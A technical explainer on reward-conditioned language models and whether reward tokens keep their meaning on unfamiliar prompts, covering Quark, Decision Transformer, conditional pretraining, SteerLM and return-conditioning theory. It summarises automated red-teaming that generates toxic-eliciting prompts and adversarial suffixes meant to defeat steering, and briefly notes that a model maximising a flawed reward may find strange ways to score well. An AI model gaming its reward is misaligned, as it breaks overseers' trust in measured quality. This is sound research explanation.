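# Do reward tokens keep their meaning when a language model meets new kinds of prompts?

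## How reward tokens are trained and used, and what can shift

A reward token is a label in a language model's input that indicates how much reward the model's answer should earn. It can be a special symbol in the model's vocabulary, a number, or a short phrase such as "Rating: 5.0". Developers train the model on many answers, good and bad, each with the label it earned. Afterwards they put the highest label in front of every new request. The model has learned what kind of text tends to follow that label, so it produces text of that kind. This relies on the label meaning the same thing at deployment as it did in training, but users soon send requests that the training data didn't include.

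Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the user's request, or prompt (*x*), the model generates an answer (*y*) one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far, then draws one according to those probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens gives p(y|x), the probability of that answer given the prompt. The base model is the model before any training with reward labels. Training with these labels turns it into a reward-conditioned model, which computes p(y|x,k), the probability of the answer given both the prompt and a label *k*.

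The reward is a number for a prompt and a response together. Sometimes a fixed rule computes it, such as one that penalises repeated phrases, but more often it comes from a reward model, a scorer trained on examples. In the usual method, which *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) describes, each training example is a prompt with two responses, one preferred to the other, and the scorer is tested on how often it picks the preferred response in pairs it has not seen. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) notes that the scorer returns a single number in the classical design. That number is usually used for reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model until its responses score higher. Reward conditioning instead gives the number to the language model as an input.

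### Origins

The method comes from both text generation and reinforcement learning. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters on text preceded by "control codes", short labels for the source or kind of text. Given the code for reviews and "Rating: 5.0", the model wrote a happy review of a hair product; given "Rating: 1.0", it wrote a complaint about a flimsy case. In the same year Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed that a learning agent take rewards as commands instead of predicting them. The commands have the form "get so much reward within so much time". Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, built the first working version. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, developed a closely related algorithm at the same time.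 They observed that even a run with a mediocre reward is a perfect example of how to earn that amount. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, later applied the idea to the GPT architecture. Their model reads a sequence of situations and actions in which each step begins with the "return-to-go", the sum of rewards still to come. The user sets the first return-to-go, and after every step the program subtracts the reward that the agent has just received.

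### Quark, step by step

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) combined these ideas into an algorithm for language models called Quantized Reward Konditioning. Its main task was to stop GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from producing toxic text. The reward was a score from 0 (toxic) to 1 (not toxic), obtained using Google's Perspective API. The training prompts were 85,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection built to draw out toxic continuations.

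1. The original model writes a continuation for each training prompt.
2. The scorer gives each continuation a reward, and the prompt, continuation and reward go into a data pool.
3. The program sorts the whole pool by reward, all prompts together, and cuts it into K equal parts, or quantiles. With K = 5, the lowest fifth gets the token r₁ and the highest fifth gets r₅.
4. The model trains on continuations from every quantile, each with its token in front of the prompt.
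5. The model writes new continuations for the training prompts, this time with the top token in front. These go back to step 2, and the cycle repeats.

At test time, the user puts the highest-reward token in front of a new prompt, and the model writes an answer. The scorer is not used at this stage, so nothing checks whether the answer deserves that label.

A reward token starts as an entry with no meaning in the model's table of embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. Training alone ties it to a kind of text, based on the reward each answer earned, regardless of what the user had requested. If the model writes something toxic under r₅, the scorer gives it a low score, the next sort places it in a low quantile, and it becomes a training example for r₁ or r₂. Kumar and colleagues' algorithm relabels its failures in the same way. Unlike the Decision Transformer, Quark does not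 track the remaining reward, because one score covers the whole continuation.

A reward token's meaning depends on how the answers are sorted. The program ranks answers to all prompts together, so an answer's label can depend on how easily its prompt draws high scores. It also sorts the pool again in every round, and because the pool fills up with answers that the model wrote under the top token, the score needed to reach the top fifth rises. Lu and colleagues found that toxicity fell in every quantile as training went on, including the worst. On the finished model, r₅ stands for the top fifth of the last pool, which is a stricter standard than the top fifth of what GPT-2 wrote at the start.

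In step 4 the program adjusts the model's parameters θ to maximise this objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{k}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D^k}\Big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x,r_k)-\beta\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t},r_k)\big)\Big]$$

Here $D^k$ is the set of answers in quantile *k*, $p_0$ is the original model, $p_\theta$ is the model in training, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before position *t*. The program picks *k* at random with equal chances, so every reward token gets the same share of training. The first term trains the model to give high probability to the answers in $D^k$, as in ordinary language-model training but with one extra token in the input.

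The second term keeps the model near its starting point. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For each possible next token *v* it takes the original probability, multiplies it by the logarithm of the ratio between original and new, and adds up the results:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta)=\sum_v p_0(v)\log\frac{p_0(v)}{p_\theta(v)}$$

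If the two models agree, the sum is zero. Suppose the original model gives two next words a probability of 0.5 each. The divergence is about 0.51 (with natural logarithms) if the new model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and about 1.61 if it gives them 0.99 and 0.01. It grows without limit as the second probability falls towards zero. The weight β sets how much the divergence counts. Lu and colleagues used 0.05 by default, and larger values gave more fluent but slightly more toxic text. The penalty discourages the new model from ruling out words that were likely under the original model, even when it is given the top reward token.

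The bad answers stay in the training set to preserve the text's fluency and variety. When Lu and colleagues trained on the top quantile alone, toxicity dropped further but the text lost much of both, which they attributed to overfitting on a small set of sequences.

### What the label should do to the probabilities

Suppose for a moment that the reward-conditioned model fits its data perfectly and that there is no KL penalty. Elementary probability then determines what it does with a label. The chance that the base model writes answer *y* and that this answer earns label *k* is p(y|x) p(k|x,y). The same chance is also p(k|x) p(y|x,k): first the chance that some answer to this prompt earns the label, then the chance that it is this answer. Setting the two equal and dividing gives Bayes' rule:

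$$p(y\mid x,k)=\frac{p(y\mid x)\;p(k\mid x,y)}{p(k\mid x)}$$

The new probability of an answer is its old probability times its chance of earning the label, divided by the average chance over all answers to that prompt. An answer therefore becomes more likely if it earns the label more often than average, and less likely if it earns it less often.

Suppose a base model gives four possible answers to a prompt, A to D, probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose also that C and D always earn the top label and that A and B never do. The average chance of the top label is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. Conditioning on that label gives A and B a probability of 0, C a probability of 0.2/0.3 = 2/3, and D a probability of 0.1/0.3 = 1/3. C is still twice as likely as D, even if D scored far better, because both scores fall in the top band and the label doesn't distinguish between them.

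The label may filter imperfectly. If human raters disagreed about A and gave it the top label a quarter of the time, A would contribute 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 to the average, which would rise to 0.4. The conditional probabilities would then be 0.25 for A, 0 for B, 0.5 for C and 0.25 for D.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, defines the same operation for any process that ends in success or failure. One example is language generation, where the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and success might be a correct answer or a good human rating. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, study what happens when a developer applies the operation repeatedly. An option with zero probability under the starting model stays at zero, and the process converges on the best result among the options that model allowed.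 On this account, a reward token redistributes probability among answers the base model could already write. Real language models give nearly every string some tiny probability, so in practice the limit applies to answers too rare to appear in the samples.

Quark departs from the ideal in two ways. The KL penalty pulls the result towards the original model, so A and B would keep some probability in the example above. From the second round on, the pool also contains answers from the model being trained, so p(y|x) in the formula describes the mixture of models that produced the pool's answers.

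Bayes' rule applies to each prompt separately, regardless of how common the prompt is. If the model had learned the right conditional distribution for every possible prompt, and the labeling rule stayed fixed, a change in the mix of prompts would leave every p(y|x,k) unchanged. But real models learn from samples, so the denominator p(k|x) matters. It is the label's coverage, meaning how often answers to this prompt or similar ones earned that label in training. If one answer in a hundred earns r₅, the formula still gives a definite result, but Quark draws one answer per prompt in each round, so its first pool will most likely contain no r₅ example for that prompt. The model's behavior under r₅ on that prompt then comes from what it learned on other prompts. If no answer can earn the label, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined, but the model will still produce an answer.

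Srivastava and colleagues' simplest estimator uses counts. Among the recorded stretches that began in a given situation and earned the requested reward in the requested time, it calculates the share that began with a given action. With limited experience, there may be no matching record, so they trained a neural network instead to generalise to situations and commands outside the data. Every reward-conditioned language model depends on the same kind of generalisation, since nearly every prompt a user types is new.

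### Three collections of prompts

*From r to Q* (2024) treats a prompt as the starting state of a process that adds one token at a time, with starting states drawn from a probability distribution. Prompt shift is a change in that distribution. Reward tokens involve three distributions that need to be distinguished, and people who say "the training prompts" often mean only one of them.

The reward model is trained on one collection of prompts and answers, or, if it is a simple classifier, on a collection of texts. The developers then choose prompts, sample answers to them, score the answers and attach labels. Users later bring their own prompts to the finished model. In Quark's toxicity experiment, the reward model was the Perspective API, an existing product with its own training history. Google defines toxicity for it in terms of comments that might make someone leave a discussion. The prompts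 for labelling came from RealToxicityPrompts. Lu and colleagues used WritingPrompts, a dataset for creative story writing, as a stand-in for unfamiliar deployment prompts.

Their sentiment experiment shows that a scorer may have to label unfamiliar kinds of text even before deployment. The scorer was a small classifier trained on SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, but the prompts for labelling came from OpenWebText, a broad sample of web pages. From the first round, then, it was labelling text on many subjects besides film.

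When the labelling prompts differ from the prompts the reward model was trained on, the reward model may assign wrong labels, and the reward-conditioned model will learn them. When the deployment prompts differ from the labelling prompts, the reward-conditioned model has to extrapolate, so it may respond wrongly to the labels even if they were all correct in training. A difference between the reward model's training prompts and the deployment prompts does not directly harm the answers, because the reward model isn't used to produce them. But it matters if someone uses the same reward model to check whether the token still works, because its scores may be inaccurate on the deployment prompts.

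Responses can shift as well as prompts. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* tests reward models separately on unfamiliar prompts, on unfamiliar responses and on both at once. In Quark, the training prompts stay the same but the responses shift, so in later rounds the scorer rates text that the original model seldom wrote.

### Order, level and validity

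"The token keeps its meaning" can stand for at least three claims.

Order holds if a higher reward token yields a higher measured reward on average. Level holds if a token yields the range or rank of reward it stood for in training. Validity is a property of the scorer, and it holds if measured reward still tracks the quality people wanted.

Suppose a scorer rates helpfulness from 0 to 10, and a model has learned three tokens: "low" for answers that scored from 0 to 3, "middle" for 4 to 6 and "high" for 7 to 10. The developers try all three tokens on new kinds of prompts and also ask people to judge the answers.

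| New prompts | Average score under low, middle and high | Do people agree with the scorer? | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel questions | 2, 5, 8 | Yes | Order, level and validity |
| Tax questions | 1, 2, 3 | Yes | Order and validity |
| Medical questions | 2, 5, 8 | No | Order and level |
| Questions in Welsh | 5, 5, 5 | Yes | Validity |

On the tax questions, the high token still produces the model's best answers, but anyone who took "high" to mean a score of at least 7 would be badly misled. On the medical questions, every score looks perfect, but the answers may be confident and wrong. In Welsh, the tokens no longer steer the model, although answers given the middle token happen to score in its range. If each token produces answers that score in its own range, and the ranges do not overlap, the order must also be right, so preserving level is a stricter requirement than preserving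 order. Preserving order or level does not establish that the scores are valid.

The difference between order and level also appears in real measurements. Chen and colleagues gave the Decision Transformer a wide range of target returns and recorded what it achieved in video games and simulated movement tasks. Target and achieved return were highly correlated on every task, but they matched almost exactly on only some, including Pong. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, examined a variant that also takes a target for the running total of harm or risk. Depending on the task, the actual total overshot the target, fell needlessly far below it, or did both at different settings. The relationship between target and result was still regular enough that they could fit a statistical model to it and use the model to choose better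 targets.

According to *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026), a model of this kind ideally represents a family of behaviours, one for each target return. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) reports that in practice users generally set the first target above the highest return theoretically possible, to push the model towards better results. They don't expect to get the return they ask for, but they assume that a higher target produces a better result, even when the target is beyond the possible range.

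These experiments come from reinforcement learning, and the agents faced the same tasks their data came from. Results can evidently miss the reward level a token specifies even when the situation hasn't changed. A low score on new prompts is therefore weak evidence that the change in prompts caused it, unless the same token reached its level on held-out prompts of the old kind.

For a token that stands for a rank, as in Quark, a tester also needs a fixed reward threshold. One option is to use the lowest reward in the top quantile at the last sort, and count how many answers generated with r₅ on new prompts score at least that high. Testing whether the tokens keep their order requires no threshold, since a tester can run the model with each token on the same new prompts and compare the average rewards. Lu and colleagues report a high correlation between token and reward in their experiments,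 which is a claim about order.

Checking whether a score is valid requires a judgement from outside the scorer. Lu and colleagues warn that their models inherit the biases of their scorer, the Perspective API. They also had people compare outputs on RealToxicityPrompts and WritingPrompts and judge which text was less toxic, which fitted the prompt better and which was more fluent.

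## The case that reward tokens carry over to new prompts

Researchers who use reward tokens expect them to work on unfamiliar prompts mainly because the training is ordinary. Quark trains the model with next-token prediction and a penalty for drifting from the original model. Lu and colleagues contrast it with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm that needs an additional model during training and has some settings that are hard to tune. Models trained by plain next-token prediction already handle new requests. A reward token is more text at the start of the input, so it should benefit from the same ability.

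Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, give a more precise version of this argument. They imagine a model trained on a mixture of Wikipedia and Reddit. The model has to guess from the preceding text which source it is continuing, and a few chatty sentences can tip it into writing like Reddit. The same reasoning applies to rewards. Without a label, the model's answers are a mixture over all the labels they might have earned:

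$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_k p(k\mid x)\;p(y\mid x,k)$$

The factor p(k|x) is the model's implicit estimate of how good answers to such a prompt usually are, and whoever writes the prompt can influence it. If the user supplies the label, that estimate is no longer part of the calculation.

Suppose answers are labelled good or bad, and 1% of good answers and 40% of bad ones contain an insult. If 90% of the answers to polite prompts are good, a model used without a label produces insults in about 5% of its answers to them (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.4). If only 20% of the answers to rude prompts are good, the rate for those prompts is about 32%. With the good label in front, the rate is 1% for both kinds of prompt. The example assumes that the 1% also holds for rude prompts. A real model has to learn this from data, because p(y|x,k) still depends on the prompt x as well as the label k.

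Advocates also see value in keeping bad answers in the training set. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, point out that deleting undesirable text makes models less capable, and that less varied data can make them less robust. If the bad text is kept and labeled, the model can learn from it without imitating it. A model that has read many insults marked as bad has had the chance to learn what makes them bad, which should help it avoid them on new kinds of prompts.

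Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, adds a safety argument. Developers can never be certain that they have the right reward function, and a model that maximises a flawed one may find strange ways to score well. Human text carries a lot of implicit information about what people want, so staying close to it is a useful constraint. By Bayes' rule, if every answer to an odd prompt is equally likely to earn the reward label, conditioning on the label leaves the base model's probabilities unchanged. The token then has no effect, which is a mild failure. However, trained networks only approximate this ideal, and some have drifted far from their starting point, as the SteerLM example below shows.

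### Quark's test on stories

In the best-known direct test, from 2022, Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large, already an old model, with five reward tokens on RealToxicityPrompts. They then tested the highest-reward token on 10,000 held-out, non-toxic prompts from the same collection and on story prompts from WritingPrompts. The model wrote 25 continuations for each prompt, and the main measure was the chance that the Perspective API would rate at least one of them toxic. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when another language model (here the larger GPT2-XL) predicts the text more accurately.

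| Model | Chance of toxic text, RealToxicityPrompts | Chance of toxic text, WritingPrompts | Perplexity, RealToxicityPrompts | Perplexity, WritingPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.520 | 0.610 | 11.31 | 12.99 |
| Quark | 0.035 | 0.018 | 12.47 | 14.49 |
| PPO | 0.044 | 0.048 | 14.27 | 15.49 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 0.050 | 60.03 | 91.16 |

Quark was less toxic on the story prompts in WritingPrompts than on RealToxicityPrompts, the kind of prompt it had trained on, even though plain GPT-2 was more toxic on WritingPrompts. This suggests that the top token's effect wasn't tied to the training prompts, since Quark's toxicity should otherwise have risen on WritingPrompts. Quark's text was nearly as fluent as GPT-2's. It was also as varied on WritingPrompts, and slightly less varied on RealToxicityPrompts.

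The other rows make it harder to credit this result to the token. PPO uses no reward token, yet its toxicity barely changed between the two collections, so a model can stay about as polite on new prompts without relying on the meaning of a token. GeDi, which steers GPT-2 with auxiliary classifiers while it writes, did far better on the stories than on RealToxicityPrompts, so story prompts may be easier to continue politely whatever the method.

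Lu and colleagues ran all five reward tokens on validation prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and at every stage of training toxicity fell steadily from the worst token to the best. This is good evidence that the tokens keep their order on familiar prompts. On WritingPrompts, they report results only for the top token, so there is no evidence that the tokens keep their order on stories, or that each one still produces the level of toxicity it stands for. Toxicity fell under every token as training went on, so a model that ignored its token on stories could still have written much less toxic text than GPT-2. Separating the effect of the token from the effect of training would require results for the lower tokens on WritingPrompts as well.

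The reward token matters on familiar prompts. When Lu and colleagues removed it and trained on only the best fifth of the answers, the chance of toxic text on the validation prompts was 0.146, compared with 0.035 for the full method.

A second weakness is that the Perspective API supplied both the rewards and the automatic grades. That makes the human ratings important, and they are more modest. Raters compared texts from pairs of models on 100 prompts from each collection, with three raters for each comparison.

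On RealToxicityPrompts, human raters judged Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's 21% of the time and more toxic 7% of the time. On WritingPrompts, the figures were 18% and 6%. Raters saw about the same improvement on both, which supports the claim that reward tokens carry over to new prompts. The gaps probably look small partly because raters saw individual continuations, most of them harmless, while the automatic measure took the most toxic of 25.

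Raters comparing Quark with PPO were evenly split on RealToxicityPrompts, at 12% each, and favoured Quark by 15% to 8% on the stories. Lu and colleagues write that people rated Quark less toxic than all the other methods in both settings, but their results include this tie and another with a model given extra training on non-toxic text. They ran each experiment too few times to give error bars, so a difference as small as 0.035 against 0.044 may mean little.

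### Good and bad tokens from the start of training

Quark adds its tokens to a finished model, whereas Korbak and colleagues used theirs from the start of pretraining, when a model first learns from large amounts of general text. Their model had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens from 1.95 million documents in the Pile, a large public text collection. They split each document into sentences, scored every sentence for toxicity with a classifier called Detoxify, and put a "good" or "bad" token before it depending on which side of a threshold the score fell. Labelling each sentence worked substantially better than labelling whole documents. They left 1% of the sentences unlabelled, which made the model slightly more capable.

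When the model wrote freely after the good token, the average toxicity score of 4,096 samples was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model pretrained in the standard way on the same data. The score kept falling as training continued, with no clear sign of levelling off. But these samples had no prompt other than the token, so they don't show whether it keeps its meaning on new kinds of prompts.

Their adversarial test does. It started from a pool of challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and each of its ten rounds had the same steps:

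1. The model under attack writes 512 continuations of each new prompt, and Detoxify scores them.
2. A program picks four prompts from the pool, favouring those that drew the most toxic text.
3. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, sees these four as examples and writes new prompts that are likely to have an offensive completion. They join the pool.

The conditional model always had the good token in front. After ten rounds, its average score was far below the standard model's, by up to a factor of ten. The most damaging prompt found for it averaged 0.16, while the standard model's worst prompts reached 0.96. The scores also rose from round to round without a clear plateau, and Korbak and colleagues conclude that such models are much more robust but not safe in every situation.

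The good token came before the prompt, and it kept most of its effect even in front of openings such as "You're so stupid, you". This makes the result more impressive, because in training the token had introduced sentences that the classifier found inoffensive, so the model had probably seen few sentences that began with an insult and still carried the good label.

The other two tasks in the study were avoiding personal information, such as names and email addresses, and writing Python code that follows the language's style guide. On personal information, the conditional model's average score again stayed well below the baseline's through all ten rounds. But its worst prompt, a list of invented email addresses, produced a score of 0.058, while the baseline's worst produced only 0.036. On code, the worst scores were 0.71 for the conditional model and 0.41 for the baseline, though these are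 weaker evidence because the scorer also counted violations in the prompt itself. Still, a good average across hostile prompts can hide a particular prompt on which the label does worse than no label.

Here too, the scorers that labelled the training data also graded the output. Unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of the words in bad sentences and uses no reward tokens, withstood the toxicity attacks better than any other method in the comparison. But it was the least robust method on personal information and scored poorly on general language tasks, so Korbak and colleagues judged conditional training the best overall compromise.

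Korbak and colleagues also tested whether it matters when labels are introduced. Some models had standard pretraining first, with tokens added only for the last half or the last tenth of the data. These models gave way under attack sooner than those labelled from the start. On personal information, one such model scored as badly after one round of attacks as the model labelled from the start did after ten. Advocates took this as a reason to introduce labels earlier. Korbak and colleagues mention that the team behind PaLM 2, a 2023 Google model, had obtained good results on toxicity by adding control tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data.

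### Qualities that show without the prompt

Toxicity is a favourable case for a reward token. A reader can usually recognise an insult without knowing what came before it, although "Yes, all of them" can be a vile answer to some questions. In the adversarial toxicity test, Detoxify scored the model's response alone. A top token for toxicity usually needs to mean only "write politely", which is the same instruction for a web page, a story and a chat. A top token for correct answers has to mean something different for every question, so success with toxicity is weak evidence about correctness. In 2022, Lu and colleagues still listed rewards based on human preferences as future work.

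Even for a quality of the favourable kind, the prompt can change a token's effect. Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive text and tested it on held-out prompts from the same source as the training prompts. With the top token, 95.0% of its continuations were positive after neutral prompts, compared with 46.6% after prompts that had led GPT-2 to write negative text. A version trained to write negative text wrote positive text 2.8% of the time after neutral prompts and 27.5% after positive ones.

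These results are a strong improvement on plain GPT-2, which wrote positive text 50.0% of the time after neutral prompts and almost never after negative ones. PPO did slightly worse than Quark on both kinds of prompt. But anyone who took the top token to mean "this will be positive" would be right about 95% of the time after neutral prompts and less than half the time after negative ones. If a larger share of prompts were negative in deployment, the token would produce positive text less often on average, even though the model hadn't changed.

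Quark's third experiment was about repetition, and its reward came from a fixed rule that counts repeated phrases. It used eight reward tokens and a smaller GPT-2 already trained on Wikipedia articles. The diversity of the model's text, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.04 to 0.35. People also preferred the less repetitive text, and their overall rating rose from 1.96 to 2.77 out of 5. When Lu and colleagues combined Quark with unlikelihood training, diversity reached 0.67 and the rating reached 3.87. These results are evidence that the score was worth raising, but they are little evidence about new prompts, because repetition can be detected without seeing the prompt and both the training and test prompts were Wikipedia passages.

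### SteerLM and the return to pretraining

How helpful an answer is depends on the question. Dong and colleagues brought helpfulness into reward conditioning in 2023 with SteerLM, which labels answers with scores for several qualities, such as helpfulness and humour. Developers first train a scorer on human ratings of these qualities. The scorer then labels existing prompts and answers, and the language model learns to produce each answer given its prompt and scores. Developers can then train the model again on answers it generates. *HelpSteer* (2023) describes the method's use on Meta's Llama 2 70B, which has 70 billion parameters and is hundreds of times larger than the models in Korbak and colleagues' experiments. It rates each quality from 0 to 4.

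Later work on SteerLM casts doubt on the advocates' case. According to *HelpSteer2* (2024), the original method doesn't explicitly make answers match the attribute values in the request. SteerLM 2.0 addresses this directly by sampling several answers to a prompt and training the model towards the distribution derived from the scorer using Bayes' rule. The revision suggests that supervised training on labelled answers isn't enough to guarantee a match.

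The second doubt is whether conditioning on a label keeps a model close to the one it started from. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) compares several methods on a dialogue task. Its own implementation of SteerLM moved far from the starting model and reached a very large perplexity, while a method that conditions on written feedback stayed close. Because this implementation differs from the original, the result doesn't settle how the original behaves, but it does show that conditioning on a label isn't enough by itself to keep a model close to its base. Quark adds an explicit penalty to keep the model close. The original SteerLM also takes most of its answers from existing datasets, so it reweights the distribution of those datasets, not the base model's.

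Since 2025, researchers have returned to using reward tokens in pretraining. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained SafeLM, a model of 1.7 billion parameters, on data in which a special tag flags potentially harmful passages. As the model writes, a search procedure favours continuations that the model is unlikely to follow with the tag, so the input needs no "safe" label. The tag serves as a warning, which helps on a new prompt only if the model recognises harm there.

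The full recipe reduced the rate of successful attacks on safety benchmarks from 38.8% to 8.4%. Besides the tag, it included filtering the data, rewriting harmful pages into educational ones and adding examples of refusals, so the drop does not measure the effect of the tag alone. Maini and colleagues report that when developers teach such a tag only during later fine-tuning, the association fails after further training on harmless data. This agrees with Korbak and colleagues' finding that labels taught early last better.

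Castillo and colleagues took the idea furthest, replacing the two labels with 844 signals for topics, styles and other features of the coming text. Their model of about 3 billion parameters receives these signals through a separate channel, which the text-generating part can read but not change. They also spliced documents together to make the next passage harder to predict from the preceding text, because training encourages a model to use a label only as far as the label adds information to the prompt.

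The researchers steered models towards 50 concepts and let an attacker add a suffix to each instruction, meant to remove the concept but keep the answer fluent. A language model judged how much of the concept remained in the answer. For comparison, they fine-tuned Pythia, an openly available model of similar size, to follow a SteerLM-style list of labels in its ordinary input.

| Method | Share of steering kept, suffixes from a search | Share kept, optimised artificial tokens |
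|---|---|---|
| Signals in a separate channel | 92% | 81% |
| SteerLM-style labels in the prompt | 73% | 33–42% |
| Plain instruction to Qwen2.5-3B | 26% | about half or less |

The artificial tokens in the last column are strings of numbers that no user could type, so they are an extreme case. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning to write ordinary text broke 11 of 33 concepts for the SteerLM-style labels and 2 of 37 for the separate channel.

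This result supports the advocates, because even labels in the ordinary input kept about three quarters of their effect against suffixes written to defeat them, while a plain instruction to Qwen kept far less. But Qwen is also a different model, so the gap may not come from the method alone. A fairer comparison is with a version of Pythia that had the same extra training but received its concept as an instruction. It kept 85% of its effect against the searched suffixes, more than the labels did, and 69% against the reinforcement-learning attacker, where the labels kept 82%. Labels in the prompt therefore had no consistent advantage over trained instructions. The signals also stand for concepts rather than amounts of reward, so the experiment tests whether a requested feature survives a hostile prompt, but not whether a request for a high score would.

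## The case that reward tokens hold only where the training data supports them

The advocates' case assumes that a network that predicts text well can also handle a familiar label in front of an unfamiliar prompt. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try anything new, have tried to prove when conditioning on a reward works. Their guarantees depend heavily on what the training data contains.

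Each recording is a trajectory, a sequence of states, actions and rewards, and its return is the sum of the rewards. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the behaviour policy is the one that produced the recordings. Return-conditioned supervised learning methods, such as the Decision Transformer, train a new policy to predict each recorded action from the current state and the return that followed it. A reward-conditioned language model fits this description, with the score of the finished answer as the return and the base model as the behaviour policy.

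With unlimited data and a network that fits it perfectly, the new policy follows the same Bayes' rule as reward tokens, applied one action at a time.

### A guarantee with three conditions

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, proved a limit on how far this ideal policy can fall short of the request. Let f(s₁) be the target return from the starting state, J the average return that the policy earns, and H the number of steps, each of which pays between 0 and 1. Then

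$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)]-J\;\le\;\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

if three conditions hold:

- **Coverage.** From every starting state, the behaviour policy earns exactly the target return with a probability of at least α.
- **Near-determinism.** At every step, the chance that the reward or the next state differs from its usual value is at most ε.
- **Consistency.** After each step, the target falls by the reward just received.

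In a ten-step task with a return of at most 10 and an ε of 0.0001, the shortfall is at most 0.04 if half of the recordings from each starting state reach the target. If only one in a thousand does, the limit is about 10, as large as the highest possible return, so it guarantees nothing. If ε is zero, the limit is zero for any positive α.

For a language model, the starting state is the prompt. The theorem allows prompts to vary at random, but the target must be attainable for every prompt. A top label that is common across the training pool doesn't meet this condition if some prompts have no response that earned it.

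Brandfonbrener and colleagues used small examples to show why the environment has to be nearly deterministic. The simplest has only one action, which gives a reward of 1 with probability ε. A user who asks for 1 gets ε on average. The agent had no better choice, but the label is far too high.

Another example has two actions. The good one gets a reward of 1 nine times in ten but appears in only a tenth of the recordings, while the bad one gets a reward of 1 once in ten and appears in the rest. Each action then accounts for the same number of successes (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1), so a policy conditioned on success picks each half the time. Its average reward is 0.5, which is better than the recordings' 0.18 but well short of the good action's 0.9. Conditioning on a different return would not help, since the only other one is 0.

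The consistency condition prevents the policy from being given a combination of state and target that appears in no recording. A language model that is scored only once, at the end of its answer, satisfies the condition automatically because the target stays the same until the answer is finished.

Real datasets are finite, so Brandfonbrener and colleagues also compared the ideal policy with the one a network learns from data:

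$$J(\text{ideal})-J(\text{learned})\;\le\;\frac{C}{\alpha}\,H^2\sqrt{2L}$$

L is the network's average prediction error on the kind of data it trained on. α now has to hold in every state along the way. C is the largest factor by which the ideal policy visits any state more often than that state appears in the recordings.

Prompt shift affects this term. The theorem assumes the same mix of starting states in training and deployment, but its proof still works with a different mix if C compares deployment states with training states. If tax questions make up 1% of training prompts and 20% of deployment prompts, C is at least 20. If the training data has no tax questions, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

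Losing the theorem's guarantee does not mean that reward tokens will fail. Taken literally, C is infinite for nearly every prompt a user types, including the story prompts on which Quark wrote less toxic text. The theorem is useful only if similar prompts count as one state, and it gives no way to decide which prompts are similar, so it does not counter the advocates' argument on this point. The analysis also supports one of their claims, since return conditioning can learn from poor trajectories that a method trained only on the best ones would discard.

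Poor coverage can be a severe problem even when the task is deterministic. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe such a task, with a good route and a bad one, where the behaviour policy seldom takes the rewarded action on the good route. Any middling return therefore comes more often from the bad route, so asking for that return leads the agent to take the bad route. Only a very high target picks out the good route, and the number of recordings needed to see such a return grows as 10 to the power H/2, where H is the number of steps. For 20 steps, that is about ten billion recordings.

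Dynamic programming avoids this problem by calculating the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. It needs good examples of the individual steps, but not a complete recording in which every step went well.

The accompanying experiments show the same pattern. Brandfonbrener and colleagues simulated a point moving on a plane with a goal in the centre, and recorded random walks that drifted towards the top right. Return-conditioned agents did well when the reward rose smoothly as the point approached the goal, but struggled when only reaching the goal earned a reward. When a ring of penalties surrounded the goal, the agents never learned to earn a positive return, because in nearly every walk that reached the goal, the penalties outweighed the reward.

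On standard benchmarks, methods based on dynamic programming outperformed return conditioning on most datasets. The margin was widest in mazes, where the recorded behaviour was very erratic. Return conditioning did well on a robot-hand task with only 25 high-quality human demonstrations. With 5,000 trajectories on the same task, dynamic programming performed as well.

### When luck earns the label

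Suppose a base model writes one of two answers to a prompt, each half the time. Answer A always scores 0.7. Answer B scores 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise.

| Requested score | Answer the model writes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | A | 0.7 |
| 1 | B | 0.3 |

Every answer that scored 1 was a B, so a request for 1 always produces B, whose average is 0.3. The highest request gives a worse result than the middle one, so the labels neither match the average results nor rank them correctly. More data wouldn't help, because the table already assumes a perfect fit to unlimited data. One reply is that such failures come from a misaligned success criterion, since getting a perfect score is a different goal from getting a good average.

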